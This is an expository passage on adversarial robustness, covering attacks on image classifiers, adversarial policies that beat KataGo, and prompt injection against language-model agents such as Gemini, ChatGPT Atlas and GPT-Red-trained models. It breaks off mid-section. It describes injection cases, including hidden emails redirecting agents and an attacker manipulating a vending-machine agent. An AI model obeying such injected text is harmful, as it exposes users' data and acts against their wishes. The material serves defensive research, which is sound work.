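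The most robust CIFAR-10 model loses less accuracy than the average, scoring 5.9 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. It still makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures, with an error rate of 6.4% compared with 0.5%. The model withstands AutoAttack on three pictures in four.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

All these robust accuracies refer to one perturbation set, and many harmless-looking changes lie far outside it. If the edge of an object separates a value of 40 from a value of 200, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes a value at the edge by 160 levels, twenty times the budget. A small rotation does the same along every sharp edge. A person sees the same picture, but adversarial training at 8/255 does not include changes this large.

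Two limits on small changes can differ more than they appear to. The second row of the table limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 0.5 on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. An attacker could therefore change a single value by 127 levels. The other limit allows all 3,072 values to change by 8 levels each, which gives a total of 1.74, more than three times 0.5. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so robustness to one set of changes does not imply robustness to the other. A network can also fail when changes of the same kind get larger. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded that size.

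*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The attacks included colour shifts, spatial distortions and compression effects as well as the usual small changes. Average robustness across the attacks had improved over earlier work, but against the worst attack for each model, all 16 did worse than random guessing. That result depends partly on how strong the strongest attacks were, though an attacker can choose which attack to use. Talluri reports a milder version of the same pattern for leading CIFAR-10 models, whose worst-case robustness across several kinds of change was 23.5 points below their average.

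Image classifiers are particularly vulnerable to changes in colour. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, cite an earlier attack that shifted hue and saturation but kept brightness, and cut the accuracy of ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, the level expected from guessing. To test how far adversarial training carries over, they trained an image classifier further with half-transparent patterns of coloured shapes laid over half of its training pictures. The classifier became much more robust to such patterns, including ones with a different structure, but not to patterns in new colours. Six people who labelled pictures under one of these patterns were right more than 93% of the time, even at its most opaque.

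One remedy is to train on several kinds of attack at once. For each picture, the training program can run every attack and learn from either the most damaging result or the average of them all. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) reports such an experiment on a small network, using one attack that limited the change to each value and another that limited the total change. Training on a single type gave the best results against that type. When the attacker could use both, training on both did better, improving a measure of worst-case robustness by 6% over training on the per-value attack alone and by 18% over training on the total-change attack alone.

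*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) found that networks trained on several types of perturbation matched specialised networks on at most one of them. The computation needed for training also grew in proportion to the number of types. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes to reduce that computation by picking one attack at random for each batch. None of these methods helps with a kind of change that the designers did not think of. Dai and colleagues regard this as the realistic case for image classification, because defenders know some of the attacks they will face but cannot describe every change that preserves a picture's meaning.

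Some security researchers think such tests demand too much of a model on its own. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that most published attacks assume access that real attackers would struggle to get. One of their examples is an attack on a hospital's system for detecting improper access to patient records. To carry it out, a nurse or doctor would need the detection model's weights and knowledge of much of a weekly log of about 82,500 accesses, although a typical physician sees only about 140 patients in a seven-day week. Attackers who can only query the model usually need so many queries that the surrounding system can detect and block them.

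Mądry and colleagues' results partly support this view. Their CIFAR-10 network was 64.2% accurate on adversarial examples made with a separately trained copy, compared with 50.0% on examples made with its own weights. But the argument is much weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, since an attacker can prepare adversarial examples offline and send only the ones that work. It also applies little to rotations or odd lighting that arise without an attacker. Eykholt and colleagues regard adversarial training as the simplest way to measurably improve the model.

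### Why a gap remains inside the set

Within the 8/255 budget, where training and testing use the same set of changes, the best network still fails on a quarter of the pictures. Researchers have proposed several causes, and Bartoldson and colleagues tested most of them together. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

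$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from the results (this α is not PGD's step size). E is the loss that would remain if the network and the dataset were infinitely large. Better synthetic pictures lower B and E.

The evidence for a shortage of data is strong. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and robust accuracy has risen as researchers added more, first from other collections and then from image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues set their record with 500 million training samples. Another of their networks, trained without any real pictures, reached 71.7% robust accuracy, more than the best previous network.

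In robust overfitting, a closely related problem, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training pictures but falls on new ones as adversarial training continues. Stopping training early helps. In Croce and Hein's comparison, a network from researchers who studied early stopping had a robust accuracy of 53.42%, about nine points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network, though other differences between the two may explain some of the gap. Fresh data also helps, because a network that sees each synthetic picture only once has little chance to memorise it. Bartoldson and colleagues found that overfitting began sooner when the synthetic pictures were of poorer quality.

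In the early work, network size mattered most. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against strong attacks assigned every picture to the same class, even though they could learn the task with ordinary training. Wider networks did much better. By 2023, the leading network was too large for the amount of data it used. It had 267 million weights and reached 70.69% accuracy under attack. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with a network of 79 million weights. According to their formula, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate.

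The remaining explanation is that some of the altered test pictures no longer match their labels. A change of 8 levels is hard to notice in a large photograph, but in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels it can make a horse look like something else, especially when the attack targets a robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 altered pictures that their best network misclassified to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a language model that accepts images. They judged 727 invalid because too few of these raters could recognise the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

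Assuming people would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. This is a rough figure from three raters, and the comparison probably favours people because the attack targeted the network. Invalid pictures explain only part of the gap, since the other 1,902 failures (72%) were on pictures that the raters could still recognise. With the invalid pictures removed, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the average person's to 96.46%.

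### Whether more data and compute would close it

Optimists can point to a decade of rising robust accuracy. More data, better synthetic images and a better balance between data and network size all helped, and Bartoldson and colleagues gained three points largely by using more compute and using it more efficiently. No experiment has reached a point where further scaling stopped helping.

Their formula predicts that, even with unlimited synthetic pictures of perfect quality, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, close to the human figure. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best network reached 74% with a little over 10^21 operations, so gaining the remaining 17 points would take hundreds of millions of times as much compute.

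Zimmerli and colleagues found similarly slow returns in 36 vision models, most of which had no adversarial training. They measured attack success rate as the share of correctly labelled pictures that an attacker without access to the weights could make a model misclassify, using masks, added objects, corruptions and changes of style. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in this rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a fall of 13.4. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the two effects are hard to separate. The fitted line for data gives a success rate of 23% at 22 billion pictures, the largest dataset in the study, and would reach zero only at about 4 × 10^17 pictures if the trend continued. Data quality can partly make up for quantity. DINOv2-G, the most robust model in the study, had an attack success rate of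 10.3% and came from a family whose developers had selected the training data carefully. The best SigLIP models nearly matched it, but had trained on about 155 times as much data.

The predicted plateau is less certain than the slow pace. It is extrapolated from one family of networks on one small dataset to far more compute than any experiment has used, and its agreement with the human figure may be partly luck. The formula also describes the training methods of 2024, and better ones could change its constants. Amini and colleagues gained 1.57 points with almost no additional compute. But it would take about nine more gains of that size to raise the current record to 90%, and none had appeared in two years on the leaderboard Bunzel examined. Even a network that reached the plateau would have been shown robust only to changes of up to 8/255 per value, because Bartoldson and colleagues fitted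 the formula to attacks within that limit.

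## The Go program KataGo: hardening against a known attack

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) argued in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the board game Go is unusually well suited to attempts at robustness. An attacker can only pass or place a stone on one of at most 361 empty points, and the score decides who has won. With photographs, by contrast, researchers have to guess which changes an attacker might make, and a large enough change can make even the correct label doubtful. The best Go programs also play far better than people do, and since their whole task is to beat opponents, there is no fundamental reason why greater robustness should make them play worse. The team tested three defences on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, against a type of attack that people already understood.

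Go has about 10^172 possible positions. That is far fewer than the number of near-copies of one small photograph, but still far too many for any computer to check.

### How KataGo picks its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last of its liberties, which are the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally "alive", or permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so much of the skill in Go is judging which groups will survive.

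KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, which is roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself and training on the results, a method called self-play.

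Tseng and colleagues estimated that a KataGo network from late 2023 needs only 64 visits to play better than any human. People can still win with a head start. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin also had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

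### Rings that look alive

In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how close KataGo had come to this ideal. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of each game. When the adversary looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it had no other access to the network.

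The first adversary exploited a quirk of the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose 99.9% of games. After Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule against early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. The new adversary loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

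The adversary starts by placing a small group of stones where KataGo can surround it. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties, but it plays elsewhere. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

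In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, posting as lightvector, suggested how the network might go wrong. To judge whether a group is safe, it may in effect start at one stone, follow the group in every direction until it ends, and add up the liberties and eyes along the way. On a ring, the path never ends, so the network would keep counting the same liberties. If a ring has five liberties and the stones surrounding it have seven, the ring will run out first, but a network that counts the ring's liberties twice gets ten and treats the ring as the stronger group. Wu called this account an oversimplification. He also estimated that such a method gives the right answer on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so self-play would do little to correct it.

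Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the problem inside the network by comparing its activity on two positions, one with a ring and one where a single different stone broke the ring. Activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Later adversarial training altered the same channels. This evidence suggests where the network handles rings but doesn't show what it calculates there, so Wu's explanation remains a hypothesis.

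A language model trained on Go makes a comparable mistake. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether such a model can recognise atari, which is when a group has exactly one liberty left. In 1,000 pairs of similar positions, the same move put a group in atari in one position but not in the other. The model judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it answered "atari" both times. It seems to have learned what a group short of liberties looks like without reliably counting the liberties.

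Other superhuman Go programs share the ring weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

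### Training on known positions

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 with a mild form of adversarial training. They started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of ring. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits. This was a very large improvement, though by the 3/n rule the result is still consistent with a win rate of up to 6%.

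The defence worked only against an attacker that did not adapt. Tseng and colleagues trained the old adversary further against the defended program, using 8% as much compute as the defence's training had used, and its win rate went from 0% back up to 92%. It won with a slight variant of its original strategy.

They measure robustness in Go mainly by the least computation an attacker needs to train a program that beats KataGo in a given share of games, as a fraction of the computation used to train KataGo. For a win rate of 50%, this fraction cannot exceed 100%, because an attacker could repeat KataGo's own training to get an equally strong program. Each successful attack gives only an upper limit on the minimum, since someone may yet find an attack that needs less computation.

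The table shows how attackers fared against successive KataGo networks. The compute share counts all of an attacker's training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's compute share | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
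| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |

The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the "superko" rule blocks the recapture. This rule, part of most versions of Go, forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position. One of the attacker's groups that had seemed dead then survives, and KataGo loses the game. The network had the relevant information, because one of its inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. The mistake is only a few moves deep, and the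 attack works much less well when KataGo searches more.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from these two newer attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring attack, which had previously won 65% of games at 4,096 visits, won 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which builds a bigger, oblong ring. It needed 293 GPU-days of additional training (a GPU-day is one day of computing on an Nvidia V100 chip), about a quarter of what its predecessor had needed. It won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits.

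### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The official defence used a small number of positions and relied on people to find new attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated both the attack and the defence in a procedure called iterated adversarial training. In each round, they first trained KataGo, which played the latest attacker in 18% of training games and itself in the rest to preserve its general strength. They then froze KataGo and trained the attacker until it found a way to win or used up its compute budget. They ran nine rounds, starting from the undefended network of June 2022 and the original ring attacker.

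In every round, KataGo was soon winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on, and it kept its resistance to attackers from earlier rounds. The final network beat all eight attackers it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then tested it against the attacker from the ninth round, which it had never faced, and against two more that they trained separately. They named one "atari" because it leaves many of its own stones open to capture, and the other "stall" because it passes on its first few moves.

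| Attacker | Compute share | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stall | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Ninth round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |

All three attackers used rings. At 512 visits, where KataGo is superhuman, an attacker trained with under 5% of the final network's compute beat it four times out of five. At 4,096 visits, the ninth-round attacker won more than half its games, while the two separately trained attackers won almost none. An evaluator who had tried only those two might well have concluded that search had solved the problem.

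Three of the nine rounds gave similar false reassurance. The attackers in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did poorly against the networks they were training to beat, so those networks looked robust, but the ninth-round attacker later beat them all. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had become stuck refining the first strategy that partly worked. Even when an attacker stops improving, that is weak evidence that it has reached its limit. The original ring attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even against heavy search.

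Research on other learned agents supports the same caution. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that tested six defences against one attack method, run with 432 different settings. The strongest 5% of settings against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. A tester who reuses the settings that broke the last defence will therefore tend to overrate the next one.

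The figure of 5% also makes the atari attack sound less compute-intensive than it was. The final network took 28,296 GPU-days of compute, but 21,681 of these went into the original KataGo, before anyone tried to harden it. The nine rounds of defence training and the eight attackers they used took about 4,400. The atari attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, roughly a third as much as the hardening it overcame.

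The hardening probably also made KataGo somewhat weaker in general. With both at 4,096 visits, the original network won 66% of games against the final one. This training procedure did not produce both robustness and ordinary strength, though the two may not fundamentally conflict in Go.

### A different architecture

KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that it processed the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that this might encourage a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably the other programs with the same weakness were convolutional too. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets information pass directly between any two of them. The program learned entirely from its own games, so it could not have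 copied the weakness from a convolutional program.

The transformer version of KataGo has an estimated strength equal to that of the best human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But it had the same weakness as the convolutional version. The original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After more training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The extra training took about 409 GPU-days, which is a lot of compute relative to the 563 GPU-days used to train the transformer itself.

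The experiment rules out convolution as the sole cause, though a much deeper transformer might behave differently. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with a style like its own will rarely see large rings, and if both sides misjudge a ring in the same way, neither will exploit the mistake. KataGo has since adopted transformers itself. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is evidence of better play in ordinary games, where large rings are rare.

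### Particular shapes or a general concept

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the hardened networks still do not represent the general concept of a ring, even after training on many examples in which a ring decides the game. Their main evidence is how the attackers' play changed over the nine rounds. The networks resisted the versions of the attack they had trained on but lost to the next one. One attacker built a very large group inside the ring, and others built a small one. Some used ko, a pattern in which the players can take turns recapturing a single stone. By the ninth round, the attacker had settled on a compact diamond shape. These differences hardly matter to a person. Anyone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all, because the remedy is to capture the inside group before the attacker captures the ring.

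They call a system "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not, at any point, take over a few decisions and consistently get a much better result. None of the defended programs passes this test, because an amateur who took over at the critical moment would make the right move against these attacks almost every time.

This is a reasonable reading, but it is inferred from how the networks play. Wang and colleagues compared internal activity only for an early stage of the official defence, and they located a difference without explaining it. The hardened networks might have learned a rough version of the concept that works for most rings and fails for some. Fights over rings also vary, since the ring may have a large eye, a small one or none, and its fate can depend on the liberties of several other groups. A network could recognise that a group forms a ring and still misread the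 fight around it. An account of what the network calculates would distinguish these possibilities more easily than further game results would.

### How much harder the attacks became

The defences made KataGo harder to attack. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the original attacker won 97% of games after 2,223 GPU-days of training. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network won 75% after a total of 3,671 GPU-days. The ninth-round attacker won only 59% after 7,337 GPU-days, more than three times the original attacker's compute. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, also reports that new attacks take more compute to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

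The attacks also became narrower. The ring attacker that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that adversarial training had closed off many alternatives. The hardened networks were also harder for people to beat. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, includes a game in which an expert beat the December 2023 network by hand at a single visit, but notes that the technique requires more precision as visits increase and is hard for people to learn.

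Other results suggest that KataGo's defences are limited. The compute totals include failed experiments and rounds in which the attacker got stuck, so a more direct route to the same strategy might need much less compute. With little search, the nine-round network was no harder to attack than the original. After 500 GPU-days, the atari attacker was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the first ring attacker had learned to exploit undefended KataGo. KataGo also has to add more search to overcome the strongest attackers than to beat a copy of itself, even though those attackers are weak players.

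Whether adversarial training could eventually succeed depends largely on how much compute it takes to find attacks. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Learning to resist a known attack takes little compute, so if finding attacks also took little, developers could train on a far larger and more varied collection. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would raise the compute needed to exploit KataGo to an impractical level. But if each new variant of the ring needs its own examples, the collection might have to be enormous. Tseng and colleagues therefore also call for training methods that generalise from fewer attacks.

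Work on other games has begun to address how much computation the search takes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that looks directly for game situations in which a given program plays badly. It works with any type of program and doesn't train an attacker, which was the computationally demanding part of the Go experiments.

In cooperative games, an attacker playing as a teammate can ruin the result by refusing to help, which reveals nothing about the other player's weaknesses. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) introduces a method that prevents such sabotage. In Overcooked, where players share a kitchen, the method revealed that one program relied on its partner moving around it clockwise. In a simpler game, training with the method produced programs that scored well against two kinds of attack, but both attacks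 came from the same family of methods as the training.

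## Language-model agents: training against prompt injection

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser or an email account. An opponent in Go can only place a stone or pass, but the text an agent reads may have been written by anyone. Prompt injection is text from a third party that the agent reads and wrongly obeys. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's unread email when one message contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger. If the agent forwards them, the injection has succeeded without anyone breaking into the user's computer or stealing a password.

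### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software avoids a similar problem by keeping commands and data apart. A database can receive a customer's name through a channel reserved for data, so if the customer types a command into the name field, the database treats it as text and doesn't run it. A language model has no such channel. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved email reach it as one long sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part came from, but the model has only learned from examples to give some parts more authority than others. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness to current models' inability to distinguish perfectly between instructions, which they should trust, and data, which they should not.

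Researchers could define one family of harmless changes to photographs, because altering each pixel by at most 8/255 leaves a picture looking the same. No comparable limit works for text. Inserting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite or a translation can leave an instruction intact. An injection can also have the same wording as a legitimate request. "Send the invoice to the accounts department" is legitimate if the user typed it, and an attack if a stranger hid it in a web page that the agent was only supposed to read. If it appears in a colleague's email that the user asked the agent to deal with, whether it is legitimate depends on what the user meant. Nobody has written a specification that settles all such cases.

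Shi and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, express the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. Let u be the user's request, d the private data that the agent can see and a the attacker's text. S(u, d, a) is 1 if the agent hands over the data and 0 if it does not. The attacker usually knows neither u nor d, and so looks for a single text that works on as many users as possible. That text can do no better than texts written separately for each user:

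$$\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\bigl[S(u,d,a)\bigr]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ S(u,d,a)\Bigr]$$

If one text works on half of all users and a different text works on the other half, the left side is 50% and the right side is 100%. Attacks on image classifiers correspond to the right side, because the attacker sees each picture before altering it. Shi and colleagues concentrate on the left side, since a universal attack takes little effort per victim and can reach many people at once. An attacker who knows the victim well comes closer to the right side, so a good score against universal attacks is weaker evidence of robustness to targeted ones. Both sides take the maximum over every text an outsider could write.

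### An early attempt with a text classifier

Adversarial training on text without a perturbation set predates today's agents. In 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, published *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They wanted to know whether adversarial training could bring failures close to zero, as is necessary when a single failure could be catastrophic. They used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued short passages of fiction, and a classifier had to reject every continuation in which somebody got hurt.

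Contractors searched for texts that described an injury but that the classifier accepted. Some used a tool that helped them find wordings likely to get past the classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on the failures and then measured how long contractors needed to find a new failure. The average time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary text.

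Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the effort of an attack, but at 26 minutes per failure, one contractor with the tool would still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. The times are also for the kinds of attack that the classifier had trained on, so they give little evidence about a new kind. Redwood later added a note to its announcement of the project, calling the original tone too positive for such weak results.

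### Hardening Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini, published in May 2025, applied the same idea to a product that handled people's real email. Shi and colleagues built automated attacks and ran them continuously against past, current and forthcoming versions of the model. They could not use real secrets, so they wrote fictional conversations containing fictional private data. They had each attack program improve its text on some of these conversations, then tested it on others. An attack succeeded if the model produced a validly formatted tool call that would send the private data to the attacker.

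The team first tested defences that people can add around a model without retraining it. These included rewording the retrieved text before the model reads it, screening it with a separate classifier and asking the model to check its own behaviour. Many of the defences did well against a fixed set of attacks but much worse when the attack programs could adjust to the defence. Small changes to an attack were often enough to get past it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern well beyond Gemini in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), where most of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks failed once the attacks adapted to them.

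For Gemini 2.5, the team therefore trained the model itself to carry on with the user's original request in scenarios where the automated attacks had placed an injection. Shi and colleagues report that this made Gemini harder to attack with no noticeable loss of performance on other tasks. Adversarial training of image classifiers, by contrast, makes them less accurate on clean pictures. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent loses nothing useful by ignoring injected instructions, whereas a robust image classifier has to stop using details that help it tell a cat from a dog.

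Shi and colleagues also found that more capable models were sometimes easier to attack, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow injected instructions better. A weak model may resist an attack only because it cannot carry out the attacker's task, so a low attack success rate does not necessarily show that a model can resist injection. A fair test has to check that the agent still completes the user's task.

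Shi and colleagues claim that training improves the model's resistance to known attacks, but they don't call the model truly robust, because nobody can list all possible attacks. Formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings. The team wants defences at every layer, including the model, the application around it and the hardware underneath, with the stated aim of making attacks harder and more expensive.

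### The case for rapid repair

OpenAI reached a similar view about its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which it launched in October 2025 with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. Soon afterwards, several security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a shared document could change what the agent did (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published that December, compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". An agent may encounter hostile text in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, forums and any web page, and it can do almost anything in the browser that the user can.

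OpenAI responded by trying to find and repair weaknesses faster than outsiders could exploit them. It used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whichever of a model's attempts earn a reward, to train a language model to attack the browser agent. Before settling on an attack, this model could test it in a simulator, see how the agent would respond and revise it. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a hostile email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that had succeeded against the current one, and released it to all Atlas users.

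The argument for this approach is that a developer has advantages over an outsider. OpenAI has the model's weights and far more computing power than most attackers. It can also read the agent's full reasoning, which it does not show to the public. Its own attacker had already found strategies that did not appear in its human testing or in outside reports. A fix reaches every user at once, and the developer can use what it learns to improve monitoring and other safeguards as well as the model.

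The main problem with rapid repair is that the developer must find every weakness first, because an attacker needs only one. After each repair, attackers can look for new weaknesses, as they did with KataGo. Software companies have faced the same cycle for decades, but a programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can often show that the fault is gone. Retraining makes a known injection less likely to work, and a slightly different one may still succeed. OpenAI acknowledges that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where they can, check its requests for confirmation and avoid very broad instructions, which suggests that it is not confident that repair is enough.

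### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger version of the same method. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, also called GPT-Red, with about as much computing as OpenAI had recently used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its main models. They call it the largest safety training run on record. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained alongside a varied group of defenders.

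Each round of training starts with an ordinary task for an agent, such as searching the web or fixing a program. The training system picks a defender, a goal for the attacker, GPT-Red, and one place where GPT-Red may put text, such as a single search result. GPT-Red can try drafts on the defender before it submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider could not reach. If the attack passes, the defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red receives a reward if the defender achieves the attacker's goal. The defender receives one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it cannot succeed by refusing to do anything. Both models then learn from the result.

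Wallace and colleagues had first tried a single defender, but the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders, the attacker had to probe each for its own weaknesses. Attacks that worked on one of nine defenders often failed on the other eight. A defender also became more robust, and improved faster, when it trained against an improving attacker than when it trained against a fixed one, even if the fixed attacker could revise its drafts.

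OpenAI tested GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios, which it rebuilt from a public competition where people had tried to inject instructions into agents. The company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while people had found one in 13%. An evaluator who relied on the human result would have thought 87% of the scenarios were safe, when at least 84% were not. The ability to test and revise drafts explains part of the gap. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without being able to query the defender and considerably better when it could, though not as well as GPT-Red.

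GPT-Red also succeeded against a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and taking orders. After practising on a simulation, it attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. Several tests measured the result. They give very different figures, as the table shows.

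| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections across a broad set of tasks | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's attacks in the rebuilt competition | under 4% |
| One class of direct injection that an early GPT-Red discovered | about 4% |
| Attacks, datasets and a whole field of work withheld from training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Stored attacks that people wrote for the competition | 0% |

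The 0.05% figure is for direct injections against a version of the model named GPT-5.6 Sol. In a direct injection, the hostile text comes from the user and is meant to override the developer's instructions. The closest figure for third-party text, below 4%, is up to eighty times as high. Both are averages over attempts, whereas the 84% is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked.

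An average can also hide a particular weakness. The success rate for the class of direct injection in the third row fell from about 95% against GPT-5.1 to about 4%, but that is still about eighty times the average for all direct injections, probably because the average includes many weak attempts. The tests in the fourth row are meant to be hard. They include the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, after GPT-5.6 had trained on the weaker half, and programming tasks of a kind left out of GPT-5.6's training against injections. Wallace and colleagues caution that ambiguous cases and grading errors keep any model from a perfect score, so some of those failures may not be real.

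The improvement does not seem to come from the agent doing less. OpenAI reports that the model's normal abilities were unaffected and that it did not refuse legitimate requests more often. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

### Ten thousand attempts

Whether 0.05% is a low rate depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

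$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With p at 0.0005 and n at 10,000, (1 − p)^n is about 0.0067, so the attacker has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. The next table shows how many attempts the attacker needs at three of the rates measured for GPT-5.6.

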